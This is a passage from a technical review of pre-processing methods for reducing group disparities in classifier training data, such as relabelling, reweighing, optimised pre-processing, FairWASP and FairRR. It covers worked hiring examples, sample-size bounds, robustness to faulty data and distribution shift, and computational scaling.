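In another test, the researchers trained classifiers on the original records with increasingly strict fairness penalties. As the gap closed, AUC fell on the original test data and rose on the altered test data.

The mortgage results do not show that the altered labels are closer to the truth. The method had already made the groups' outcomes nearly equal, so classifiers with equal rates across groups would tend to agree with those labels whether or not they were right. The researchers' simulation is better evidence because it includes data from the fair world. Over 25 runs, classifiers with smaller gaps between groups also did better on that data. But the researchers built the simulated world to match their assumptions, and a lender would need independent reasons to believe its causal diagram was correct.

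### When the groups really differ

If ten of the rejected women in the hiring example were qualified, then 60% of the men and 40% of the women deserved to be hired. Any decisions that hire men and women at equal rates must then be wrong about at least ten people. Relabelling brings both rates to 40%, which takes the "hired" label from ten men who deserved it. When the true rates differ like this, lower accuracy against the true labels does mean more mistakes.

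Correction can even cause more wrong decisions than the original bias. In the university example of Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, women mostly apply to the programme that is harder to enter. The biased process admits 50 too few women and 50 too many men, so it makes at least 100 wrong decisions. Ordinary relabelling admits 60 too many women and 60 too few men, so it makes at least 120.

Their conditional approach separates the part of the gap that a legitimate attribute explains:

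explained gap = Σ R(e) × [P(e | men) − P(e | women)],

where e is a programme, R(e) is the fair admission rate for that programme, and P(e | men) is the share of men who apply to it. With fair rates of 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, this gives 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. Local relabelling uses a separate ranking within each programme to choose which labels to change. It also moves some places from one programme to the other:

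| Programme | Women gaining a place | Men losing a place | Total places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40 | 10 | 170 → 200 |
| Computer science | 10 | 40 | 430 → 400 |

The university's total stays at 600, but medicine needs 30 more places. The university could avoid this by using each programme's existing overall rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. That would raise the explained part of the gap from 12 points to about 16. But medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, who are treated unfairly there, so using it would count some of the bias as legitimate. The midpoint between the men's and women's rates gives both equal weight.

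Favier and colleagues place such rules on a scale they call conditional parity, which requires equal rates among people who share chosen attributes. Choosing no attributes gives demographic parity, while choosing all of them requires only that people with identical files have the same chance. In the hiring example, degrees would account for just 6 of the 40 points if accepted as a legitimate explanation, so most of the correction would still be necessary.

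### Comparing methods that accept different numbers

Verwer and Calders's warning about unequal totals also applies to other classifiers. When Žliobaitė varied the cut-off of a single logistic regression on the Adult data, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates shrank towards zero as the model came close to accepting everyone or no one.

Žliobaitė therefore divides the gap by the largest one possible at the same acceptance rate, which arises when the classifier accepts everyone in the favoured group before anyone else:

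largest gap = min(a / f, (1 − a) / (1 − f)),

where a is the share of people accepted and f is the favoured group's share of the population. In the hiring example, the employer accepted 40% of applicants, so the largest possible gap was 0.8 and the actual gap of 0.4 was half of it. Naive Bayes with sex accepts 30%, all of them men, and its gap of 0.6 is the largest possible.

Žliobaitė then relabelled half of the Adult records, using a logistic regression to rank people, and tested three kinds of classifier on the other half. The classifiers trained on relabelled data did not use sex as an input.

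| Classifier | Predicted high income | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 24.7% | – | 19.9 | 54% |
| Naive Bayes with sex | 15.4% | 81.9% | 13.5 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes, relabelled | 15.4% | 81.5% | 6.8 | 30% |
| Logistic regression with sex | 20.2% | 84.9% | 18.3 | 61% |
| Logistic regression, relabelled | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 | 21% |
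| Decision tree with sex | 19.6% | 85.1% | 17.9 | 62% |
| Decision tree, relabelled | 22.9% | 83.5% | 6.1 | 18% |

As in Verwer and Calders's test, ordinary naive Bayes appears less discriminatory than the recorded labels only because it predicts so few high incomes. After relabelling, naive Bayes and logistic regression have almost the same gap between the groups' rates of high-income predictions, but the ratio of those rates is closer to one for logistic regression because it predicts high incomes for many more people.

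The same adjustment helps interpret Islam and colleagues' results on Adult, where reweighing left a smaller gap than optimised pre-processing but a worse ratio. If men were still ahead, the gap was about 15% of the largest possible gap after reweighing and 8% after optimised pre-processing, which supports the ratio's ranking of optimised pre-processing above reweighing.

Žliobaitė recommends measuring accuracy with Cohen's kappa, (A − R) / (1 − R), where A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the accuracy of random decisions with the same acceptance rate. Kappa makes classifiers with different acceptance rates easier to compare, but it still treats the recorded labels as correct. If an organisation has a fixed number of jobs or loans to offer, it can set every classifier to accept that number of applicants, then compare ordinary accuracy and the gaps between groups.

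The number of people accepted can also determine which group a correction favours. When Žliobaitė varied the cut-offs of classifiers trained on relabelled data, relabelling removed some discrimination overall but was imprecise at many acceptance rates. At some rates it reversed the gap, favouring women. An employer who tests a classifier while filling 40 posts should therefore test it again before using it to fill ten.

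## Do the results hold with small samples, faulty data or a different model?

Most of the experiments so far used thousands of fairly clean records and tested each classifier on people from the same population as the training data. An employer that corrects its own files may have only a few hundred records, some of them wrong, and may want to use the classifier in a new region. Researchers have studied several of these risks for reweighing and optimised pre-processing, but fewer for the naive Bayes methods.

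### How many records does optimised pre-processing need?

Optimised pre-processing treats the shares in the training records as the true shares in the population. In the employer's files, 4 of the 100 applicants are hired women with degrees, but in a much larger pool the share might be 2% or 7%. A rule that closes the gap in the files can therefore leave a gap among new applicants.

Calmon and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Suppose the program finds its rule from n records with a support size of m, and the changed records meet the tolerance ε. If the program then applies the rule to new people from the same population, the difference between groups will, with probability 1 − β, exceed ε by no more than roughly

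√[(m/n) log(1 + n/m) + (1/n) log(1/β)].

The same expression limits the increase in utility loss. "Roughly" means up to a constant factor, which the paper does not give. The second term is usually tiny, so the error depends mainly on the number of records for each kind of person.

In the published COMPAS experiment, two races, three age bands, three bands of prior offences, two levels of charge and two labels give a support size of 72. Each round of cross-validation trained on about 5,800 of the 7,214 records. The table shows the first term's contribution for this experiment and some other cases, before the constant factor:

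| Case | Support size | Records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring example | 8 | 100 | 0.46 |
| COMPAS with race (published version) | 72 | 5,800 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS with race and sex (preprint) | 144 | 5,000 | 0.32 |
| COMPAS with race, if there were far more records | 72 | 230,000 | 0.05 |

The target in the published experiment was a difference of at most 0.05. Adding an error of 0.23 gives 0.28, which would break the four-fifths rule, so the bound does not guarantee that the result meets the rule. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 40 times as many training records.

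The preprint gave a more favourable formula, √[(1/n) log(n/β)], which hid the effect of the support size in a constant. For 5,800 records and 95% confidence, this formula gives 0.045, just below the target. A NIPS reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper objected that the formula left out the most important term and supplied a version that includes m. The published paper states the bound in that form. The reviewer also noted that each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the support size, so the number of records needed grows exponentially. The reviewer raised the paper's score after Calmon and colleagues replied.

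The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error is probably much smaller. As a rough estimate, if two groups each had 2,900 people and about 45% of each had the favourable label after correction, sampling error would typically change the ratio of their rates by about 3%. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it ignores that the program fitted the rule to these particular records. But it agrees better than the bound does with the experiment, in which discrimination on unseen test records came close to the targets of 0.05 and 0.1.

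Another reviewer complained that the bound does not cover individual fairness. Calmon and colleagues replied that the distortion limit is a property of the rule and holds for any population. This is correct for any one kind of person with a known label, but a small sample can still make the program choose a poor rule within that limit, particularly for rare kinds of people. Calmon and colleagues concede in the preprint that if a kind has too few records to estimate its rate, it is hard even to check for discrimination, and trying to control it may be meaningless.

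### Small samples in practice

Islam and colleagues trained the methods on samples of the Adult data ranging from 100 to about 36,000 records. Most gave stable results from 1,000 records upwards. Reweighing needed the fewest, reaching its best balance of accuracy and fairness with as few as 100. This makes sense because its weights depend on only four counts, however many attributes the records contain. The researchers do not single out optimised pre-processing as good or bad with small samples.

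However, stable results are not necessarily fair. In *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared six methods on training and test records. Some of the methods that came closest to fairness in training did noticeably worse on the test records. They attribute this to ordinary reweighing giving everyone in the same category the same weight, which can leave many people close to the cut-off. A slight difference between the training and test records then changes many decisions.

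Their own method gives more weight to people near the cut-off. It uses the same formula as Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, but replaces the recorded labels with the classifier's current predictions and recalculates the weights as training proceeds. Like the count-adjustment loop of 2010, it keeps checking the model's decisions. The comparison of training and test results measured whether deserving people in each group had the same chance of acceptance, so it is only indirect evidence about demographic parity.

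### Errors that affect one group more

Islam and colleagues also tested the effect of faulty training records. They damaged the COMPAS data in three ways:

- swapping people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions
- rescaling the number of prior convictions and adding random noise to ages
- deleting races and reoffending labels, then filling the gaps with standard software

The errors affected 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of the others. Unequal error rates like these can arise in practice. Islam and colleagues cite evidence that African-American patients are more likely to attend clinics with less accurate records.

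The first kind of error records a 30-year-old with two convictions as a two-year-old with 30 convictions. The bands from the 2017 experiment then place this person in the youngest age band and the highest band of prior offences. A classifier therefore learns about young defendants with many offences partly from people who are neither young nor frequent offenders, and most of those people are African-American.

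For each method, the researchers discuss the kind of damage that affected it most:

| Method | Loss of accuracy | Loss on the fairness measure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Most pre-processing and in-processing methods | 5–10% | Usually under 5% for demographic parity, 8–20% for equal error rates |
| Reweighing | 2–4% | Usually under 5%, like other methods that target parity |
| Optimised pre-processing | Probably 5–10% | Among the smallest |
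| Post-processing methods | 2–5% | 5–10% |

Reweighing lost less accuracy than most, but it had already given up more before anyone damaged the data.

Islam and colleagues suggest that methods aiming at parity cope better with faulty data because they make the data meet a fixed target that stays the same even if the records are wrong. Reweighing's weights, for example, depend only on group and label, so errors in age or prior convictions don't change them. Methods that equalise error rates, however, depend on correct predictions, which errors in the attributes make less likely.

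Post-processing methods do not use the attributes, so the first two kinds of damage had little effect on their fairness. The third harmed it more because they use the recorded groups and labels.

Islam and colleagues conclude from these results that post-processing is more robust, and that the other two classes of method fail to produce fair models when the training data are faulty. That is too harsh on the methods that aim at demographic parity, for which faulty data mainly lowered accuracy. Optimised pre-processing lost very little fairness, and so did the post-processing method that reverses borderline predictions. The results also come from a single dataset, and the researchers chose the errors to show where classifiers can go wrong, not to cover every possibility.

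An organisation should still fix errors in its records before it corrects them for bias. A correction can make the groups' rates equal even when the data describe many people wrongly, and a classifier trained on those data will give jobs or loans to the wrong people in both groups.

### Does the correction work with any classifier?

Islam and colleagues corrected the Adult data with each pre-processing method, then trained five kinds of classifier on the result: logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest margin between the two labels), a random forest of 40 trees, a nearest-neighbour classifier using 33 neighbours, and a small neural network. Accuracy and fairness varied considerably with the classifier, but only slightly when they paired the same classifiers with post-processing methods instead.

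Pre-processing happens before the classifier is trained, which is why naive Bayes and a decision tree favoured opposite sexes after training on the same reweighed hiring files. Post-processing adjusts the decisions themselves, whichever classifier made them.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem because Islam and colleagues chose each classifier's settings to work best on the uncorrected data, then kept them for the corrected data. They recommend tuning the settings again for each combination of correction and classifier. Someone who controls the whole process can do this, and can also choose a new cut-off.

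A statistical office that publishes corrected data cannot promise that every classifier trained on the data will be equally fair. It could train several common classifiers on the corrected records and publish the gap for each, so that users know which to avoid.

Both classifiers in the 2017 experiment came close to the target. However, the experiment probably measured average probabilities, which vary less between classifiers than decisions made with a cut-off.

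### Would another split of the data change the ranking?

Friedler and colleagues took the variation between random splits as a sign that fairness corrections may be more brittle than people had thought. Islam and colleagues, however, found most methods stable, although results sometimes varied slightly more on fairness measures that a method did not target.

*FairPrep* (2019, not the 2025 benchmark of the same name) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It could not reproduce Friedler and colleagues' results directly, but found similar variation when it left the classifiers at their default settings. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the corrections but not the classifiers, so some of the variation may come from poorly fitted classifiers rather than from the corrections.

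The size of the dataset matters at least as much. The calculation below shows the typical sampling error in the gap between men's and women's rates when a third of the records are used for testing:

| Dataset | Test records | Recorded gap (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 16,300 | 19 | 0.6 |
| German Credit | about 330 | 6 | 5.6 |

A single split of Adult is enough to show that a correction has closed most of the gap. On German Credit, the error is nearly as large as the gap, so a classifier can by chance look perfectly fair or twice as unfair as the records. Islam and colleagues report similar stability on their other datasets, but this calculation and Bellamy and colleagues' repeated tests are both reasons for caution about German Credit.

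Choices that researchers make before splitting the data can matter even more. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) processed the Bank dataset, which describes a bank's marketing campaign, in several ways and ranked the same models on each version. The rankings by F1 had an average correlation of 0.75 between versions, where 1 means that the order is identical and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The rankings by how equal the models' error rates were across groups had an average correlation of only 0.04. One model was the second-fairest under one version of the data and the second-least fair under another.

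The study repeated the test with the methods from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark and found the same instability. It did not rank the models by demographic parity, and those rankings may be more stable. Even so, two papers that both report results on "Adult" or "COMPAS" may have dropped different records or merged different categories, which is another reason not to rank methods by combining results from separate papers.

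### New years and new places

Even a large, accurate dataset describes only one population at one time. The Adult data come from 1994, and as wages rise, more of the workforce earns above the $50,000 threshold.

A correction can do harm if it no longer fits. Consider the earlier rule that removes the degree from 30% of men with one and adds a degree to 24% of women without one, so that 42% of each sex have a recorded degree. The employer now opens an office in a region where 40% of men and 50% of women have degrees, and selects everyone with a recorded degree:

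| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original region, without the rule | 60% | 24% | 36 |
| Original region, with the rule | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| New region, without the rule | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| New region, with the rule | 28% | 62% | −34 |

In the new region, the correction more than triples the gap, and it now works against men.

If a group's distribution of attributes and labels shifts by a total variation distance of t, its rate of favourable labels after the correction can change by at most t. Shifts of 0.05 in each of two groups could therefore create a gap of up to ten percentage points between their rates where there was none before. Collecting more records from the old population does not help, because Calmon and colleagues' sample-size bound assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data.

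Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, created datasets from US census surveys covering several years and every state, with prediction tasks on income, employment, health, transport and housing. A researcher can correct the data for one state or year and test the classifier on another to measure the effect of the change. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) uses these datasets to study shifts between states. It notes that an earlier study of overlapping groups ignored such shifts, and that another tested its post-processing method on data from Texas.

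No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested relabelling, the 2010 classifiers or optimised pre-processing across states or years. Boulitsakis-Logothetis used the newer census data for N-naive-Bayes, but trained and tested only on 2018 data from California. The closest evidence for reweighing is Wick and colleagues' simulation, where reweighing overcorrected because the training data understated the protected group's rate of favourable labels.

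The methods also differ in how easily an organisation could update them. Relabelling, reweighing and optimised pre-processing need labels from the new population, which can take years to collect; each COMPAS label takes two years. The count-adjustment loop needs only the new applicants' groups and attributes and a target number of favourable decisions. An employer could in principle rerun it on each new pool of applicants before anyone knows who will succeed. This would correct the gap but not the accuracy, because the model's estimates of which attributes matter would still come from the old population.

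### What remains untested for the naive Bayes methods

Tests of the naive Bayes methods cover some of these risks well and others hardly at all:

| Risk | Relabelling with a naive Bayes ranking | Two naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples | No systematic test | No systematic test |
| Errors in attributes, groups or labels | Not in Islam and colleagues' tests | Simulated label bias only |
| Different classifier | Five classifiers on three datasets | Model is fixed, but the idea also worked with logistic regression |
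| Different splits | Ten-fold cross-validation | Several experiments, including Friedler and colleagues' benchmark |
| Different data processing | No known test | Only through the methods in that benchmark |
| New state or year | No known test | No known test |

Small samples are probably a bigger problem for two naive Bayes than for reweighing, because two naive Bayes fits separate models, which leaves fewer records for each estimate. In the hiring example, one more hired woman with a degree would raise the share of degree holders among hired women from 40% to 45%.

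A training gap of zero also means little when there are few records. Suppose a classifier truly selects 40% of men and 40% of women. In a pool of 50 men and 50 women, chance alone would produce a gap of more than ten points about three times in ten. The loop can force the gap in one such pool to zero, but the next pool will differ.

Errors in the attributes may do less damage to the parity of two naive Bayes, because its loop checks the model's decisions directly. The method that reverses borderline predictions also works on decisions, and it was among those that kept their fairness best on the damaged COMPAS data. But the loop only checks decisions about the training records. If half of the women's training files contain errors and the new applicants' files do not, the model will score new women differently from the women it was balanced on, and the gap between men and women can return.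 Repeating Islam and colleagues' experiment with the loop in place of one of their post-processing methods would test this.

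## Can data be corrected when there are many attributes?

The 2017 experiments with optimised pre-processing used only two or three attributes besides the protected one, and grouped their values into bands. But the Adult dataset has 14 attributes, and a bank's data may have dozens. Optimised pre-processing can't use them all, because it needs a separate probability for every possible change from one kind of record to another.

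### How quickly the rule grows

The published COMPAS experiment had 72 kinds of record. Each could turn into any of 36 combinations of attributes and label, so the program had to find 2,592 probabilities. Every extra yes-or-no attribute doubles both numbers and therefore quadruples the size of the rule. With two groups and two labels, the growth looks like this:

| Yes-or-no attributes | Kinds of record | Probabilities in the rule | Figures in two naive Bayes |
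|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the hiring example) | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 128 | 8,192 | 24 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 44 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 8.8 trillion | 84 |

At eight bytes per probability, the rule for 20 attributes would take up about 70 terabytes. Numerical attributes increase the size even more. Recording age in years, with 70 possible values, multiplies the size of the rule by 4,900, while using seven ten-year bands multiplies it by 49. The user therefore has to group numerical values into a few categories.

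In their preprint, Calmon and colleagues suggest reducing the data first, for example by clustering similar records, when there are many attributes and few people. They add that the proof of their sample-size bound can help estimate how much reduction is needed. But the program then treats everyone in a cluster as the same kind of person, so differences within the cluster no longer affect the correction.

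A program can also leave out combinations that never occur in the data. But if 45,000 people all have different records, there are still two billion pairs of old and new records. The rule would also have no entry for a new applicant whose combination of attributes is not in the data.

### Running times

Islam and colleagues measured how much time each method added to ordinary logistic regression as the number of attributes increased from 2 to 26. They used a fourth dataset, the records of 20,651 credit customers in Taiwan. Optimised pre-processing slowed down sharply and could not finish with more than 22 attributes. Several other pre-processing methods, including some that rely on causal diagrams, also seemed to slow down exponentially.

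Reweighing did not have this problem, because its weights do not depend on the other attributes. The researchers ran a version that samples records in proportion to their weights, and it was about as fast as the post-processing methods, or faster.

Optimised pre-processing got as far as 22 attributes on a computer with 8 GB of memory. A complete rule would not have fitted in that memory, since it would have needed at least tens of trillions of probabilities. The software probably processed only the combinations that occurred in the data.

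Adding records caused less trouble than adding attributes. When the researchers increased the Adult sample from 1,000 to 40,000 people, most pre-processing methods scaled well. For optimised pre-processing with a fixed set of categories, adding people changes the counts but not the number of probabilities to find.

*Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (2019) left optimised pre-processing out of its tests on a larger version of COMPAS because of the same limit. The paper's own method fits a new probability distribution to the data as a whole, so it does not need a rule for changing each record. With sex as the protected attribute, the method raised the parity ratio of a classifier's predictions on that dataset from 0.73 to between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the settings.

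### What naive Bayes gives up to stay small

The number of figures naive Bayes needs grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Two naive Bayes needs four counts for the combinations of group and label. For each yes-or-no attribute, it also needs to know how common the attribute is among hired men, rejected men, hired women and rejected women.

The drawback is that naive Bayes assumes attributes are unrelated among people with the same label, which becomes less plausible as columns are added. If the employer's files recorded each degree twice, under "education" and "attended university", naive Bayes would treat the two entries as separate evidence. Its estimate of the probability that a woman with a degree is hired would rise from one third to one half, and a third copy would raise it to two thirds. The same problem occurs in Adult, where "married" in one column and "husband" in another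 largely repeat each other.

The count-adjustment loop can still close the parity gap, but it cannot correct the ranking of people within each group, so it may give the available jobs to the wrong men and the wrong women. Relabelling is less prone to this problem because the user can train a different classifier on the relabelled data.

### Copying and deleting records

Reweighing is fast partly because it uses only sex and the hiring decision to set weights. Every hired woman in the employer's files counts double, whether her record is typical or unusual. *Fair WASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) gives each record its own weight and leaves its contents unchanged. The weights are whole numbers. A record with weight 0 is left out and one with weight 3 appears three times, so any classifier can use the new file.

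Their method, FairWASP, brings each group's rate close to the overall rate while changing the dataset as little as possible. It measures change by the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one dataset into another. Replacing a record takes more effort the more the new record differs from the old one. Total variation distance, which Calmon and colleagues used, treats replacing a 30-year-old with a 31-year-old as being as large a change as any other replacement. The Wasserstein distance treats it as a small change, so the user does not have to group ages into bands.

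In the hiring example, suppose that a difference in sex costs as much as a difference in label. The cheapest way to reach exact parity with whole-number weights is this:

| Applicants | Records before | Records after |
|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 14 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 21 |
| Hired women | 10 | 26 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 39 |

Both hiring rates are now 0.4. The program replaced 17 records, while closing the gap without changing the number of men and women would have taken 20 replacements. But the new file contains 35 men and 65 women, and all 26 records of hired women come from ten real women. A classifier could easily learn accidental features of those ten. Reweighing also gives them more weight, but it only doubles their weight and keeps each sex at 50% of the total.

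A program looking for the weights could replace any record with a copy of any other, so 10,000 records give 100 million possible pairs. Xiong and colleagues reduce the problem to a search for at most eight numbers when there are two groups and two labels. These numbers raise or lower the penalty for each kind of replacement. For example, they might lower the penalty for replacing a record with a hired woman's and raise it for replacing one with a hired man's. Given the numbers, the program can find the replacement with the lowest penalty for each record separately, then adjust the numbers until the groups' rates meet the limit.

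All hired women have the same discount, so for each record the program only has to consider the most similar hired woman, and likewise for the other three categories. The program uses attributes only to calculate how similar two records are. An extra column makes each calculation slightly longer but doesn't multiply the size of the problem. Extra records add more computation, because the program has to compare every pair once.

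Xiong and colleagues prove that whole-number weights work as well as fractional ones, provided that no record has two equally good replacements. The hiring files do not meet this condition because so many applicants are identical. Fractional weights could reach parity there with 16⅔ replacements, while whole-number weights need 17. This difference is negligible in a large dataset.

On artificial data, FairWASP took less than five seconds with up to 12,800 records, while two commercial optimisation programs exceeded the one-hour limit with more than 10,000. The commercial programs had a stricter precision target, but Xiong and colleagues say they would still have been much slower with a looser one. The artificial data had only two attributes besides the protected one, so this test does not show whether FairWASP is fast with many attributes.

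The tests of FairWASP on real data used wider tables, including all the available columns of Adult. The researchers trained a small neural network after each correction and repeated this over ten random splits. Compared with methods that included reweighing and optimised pre-processing, FairWASP consistently gave one of the best balances between AUC and equality on the Adult, Communities and Crimes, and drug-use datasets. However, the researchers measured equality by the difference in the groups' average outputs, not in decisions made with a cut-off.

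### Randomising only the labels

*FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) avoids the large rule by changing labels at random and leaving the attributes unchanged. It adapts randomised response, a survey technique in which chance decides whether a person answers a sensitive question truthfully, so that no single answer reveals much. If the chance of changing a label depends only on group and label, data with two groups and two labels need just four probabilities, however many attributes there are.

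Such changes can have the same effect as moving a cut-off. Suppose a person's probability of having the label "hired" is η. The program changes "not hired" to "hired" with probability a, and "hired" to "not hired" with probability b. The new probability of "hired" is

η(1 − b) + (1 − η)a.

If a + b is less than 1, this exceeds one half exactly when

η > (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − b).

The label-only rule from the hiring example changed the labels of a quarter of the rejected women and a third of the hired men. According to this formula, those changes lower the women's cut-off to 1/3 and raise the men's to 3/4. Modified naive Bayes reached nearly the same cut-offs on the same files, 0.331 and 0.752, after more than a hundred small adjustments to its counts.

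FairRR uses this connection in reverse, starting from the most accurate decisions that would satisfy the fairness limit and finding the label changes that would lead an ordinary classifier to make them. This combines relabelling, which edits only labels, with the optimised random changes of 2017. It also targets the classifier's decisions, whereas both older methods make the labels more equal without controlling the cut-off.

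The connection depends on a final classifier that uses the protected attribute and estimates probabilities well. Without that attribute, a classifier cannot learn a different cut-off for each group. Unlike relabelling, the method does not single out borderline cases. Zeng and colleagues report excellent accuracy and fairness, but their method has a narrower scope than optimised pre-processing. According to *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026), it handles only two labels and one protected attribute with two values.

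### Changing only what affects the predictions

Sohn and colleagues argue that many pre-processing methods correct too much. Some try to make all the attributes independent of group, which guarantees that predictions based on them will be independent too. But predictions can be independent of group even when the attributes are not. If the employer's files included height, which is related to sex but irrelevant to the job, a method that makes the attributes independent would have to distort it. This would not benefit a classifier that ignored height, and anyone using the data for another purpose would lose information.

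Their proof uses the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, which is the strongest correlation between any function of the attributes and any function of the group. It is zero only if the attributes and the group are independent. A prediction is a function of the attributes, so its correlation with the group cannot be higher than theirs. Penalising the attributes' correlation is therefore at least as strict as penalising the prediction's, and often stricter than necessary.

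The new method penalises only the correlation between the predictions and group. One neural network alters the records while another learns to predict the label from them, and training favours changes that keep the predictions accurate but weaken this correlation. Because the method adjusts the networks' weights instead of storing a probability for every pair of records, it can work with numerical attributes without dividing them into bands, and even with images.

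Sohn and colleagues also derive conditions under which models that others train on the published data become fairer and remain useful. In an artificial example, they trained a random forest, a support vector model and a nearest-neighbour model on the altered data. All three balanced prediction error and equality better than when they were trained on data altered by two methods that make the attributes themselves independent of group.

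The criticism applies less to optimised pre-processing than to those methods. Calmon and colleagues limit the relation between group and label but do not require the attributes to be independent of group. Their method can still be wasteful in another way, because its utility loss counts a change to an irrelevant column as heavily as a change to an important one.

A neural network also makes the correction harder to inspect. With optimised pre-processing, an organisation can look up the probability that the rule will move a young man into an older age band, whereas the newer method would require it to run many records through the network and compare the results.

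### Generating a corrected table

A program can generate an artificial table that resembles the original but has a smaller gap, instead of changing real people's records. Many such programs use large neural networks. *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees, which are much simpler.

The program generates one column at a time. It draws the first from the real values, fits a tree that predicts the second column from the first, and uses it to generate the second. It continues through the table, with the protected attribute near the end and the label last. Each column needs one tree, so the number of trees grows only in proportion to the number of columns.

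The program corrects only the last step. A decision tree sorts people into final groups called leaves, each with its own probability of the favourable label. The program looks for leaves where reversing the prediction would narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy. The idea comes from the specially designed decision tree that Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy published in 2010. Their tree reversed the chosen leaves completely, whereas the new program can reverse them partly. If a leaf has probability p and the user sets the strength of the correction at λ, the new probability is

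p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ.

With p = 0.8, a strength of 0.3 gives 0.62 and a strength of 1 gives 0.2. (The paper's own example gives 0 for a strength of 1, which does not match its formula.)

In the hiring example, the tree for the label does not use sex, so a synthetic applicant with a degree has a 57% chance of being hired and one without has a 28% chance, whatever their sex. That alone reduces the gap in the labels from 40 points to about 11. Reversing the leaf for degree holders at full strength lowers their chance to 43% and the gap to 5.5 points, but a classifier trained on this table with a cut-off at one half would then hire nobody. More attributes provide more leaves that could be reversed, so this method can benefit from a wide table.

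Panagiotou and colleagues report that their method improved fairness by about 50% on average while keeping predictions useful. It was 72% faster on average than the fastest of the leading rival methods, and it generated a table of 10 columns and 10,000 rows in one second on an ordinary processor. When they tried to enforce fairness in earlier columns as well, the program sometimes produced records unlike any in the original data, which would be a serious problem in fields such as healthcare.

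Their comparison covers other generators of synthetic data, but not optimised pre-processing or FairWASP. The method also assumes two groups and two labels. It partly answers Boswell and Prakash's objection to falsified records, because no real person's record contains false information, though the artificial labels still reflect a choice about how the groups ought to compare.

### Models that learn from supplied examples

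A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. An employer gives it past cases with their labels and new applicants without labels, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. The labelled cases serve as training data, so correcting them is the natural equivalent of pre-processing.

These models are accurate but not automatically fair. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 120 prediction tasks from the 2018 American census survey. The two most accurate models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, were also among the most unfair. Older methods such as logistic regression and random forests were generally less accurate and about equally unfair.

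The choice of examples affects the result. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, gave TabPFN 500 examples from each of several datasets, then repeated the test after removing 70% of the people in a chosen group. When they removed women with long working hours from Adult, the model's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.81, and the average gap for race and sex rose from 0.16 to 0.23. When they removed minority students with high test scores from a dataset of law students, the gap fell from 0.19 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues describe the model's improvements in fairness over older methods as "moderate and inconsistent".

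Neither paper corrects the examples. Kenfack and colleagues instead change the model's original training by repeatedly picking a column at random and treating it as the protected attribute. They train part of the network to predict that column and the rest to make the prediction harder. A bank can then mark sex as protected in its examples without having to supply it for new customers. This method improved fairness by 32–75% compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model and reduced accuracy by 2–11%.

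Kenfack and colleagues say that users cannot apply a fairness constraint to an off-the-shelf model for a particular task, because its internal weights stay fixed. But the bank still controls the examples, so it could relabel some of them, or copy and delete some as FairWASP does, without access to the model. Ordinary reweighing would be harder to use unless the model accepts example weights. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such corrections could change the predictions, but they are weak evidence that the gap would shrink, because it moved in different directions on different datasets.

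### Which results of 2017 still stand?

Islam and colleagues' running times are now a better guide than the 2017 report that optimisation took minutes on a laptop, at least for tables with more than a few columns. The FairWASP experiments supersede the 2017 comparison of methods on Adult. They use AUC and average outputs, as Calmon and colleagues did, but include every available column and more competing methods. They measure the difference between the groups' outputs instead of the ratio, so the new and old figures are not directly comparable. FairWASP's developers ran the comparison themselves, and an independent test would be stronger evidence.

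The percentages from 2025 and 2026 cannot be used to rank the methods either, because the 50% for synthetic tables and the 32–75% for foundation models are improvements over different starting points, on different tasks.

Unlike FairWASP and FairRR, the 2017 optimised pre-processing method has a distortion limit, which lets the user restrict how the records of each kind of person may change. FairWASP minimises the total change to a dataset but may delete one person's record and copy another's many times. FairRR controls how often labels change but does not consider whether a particular change is plausible for someone with those attributes. Neither method replaces optimised pre-processing for a table with a few coarse attributes when the user needs the distortion limit.
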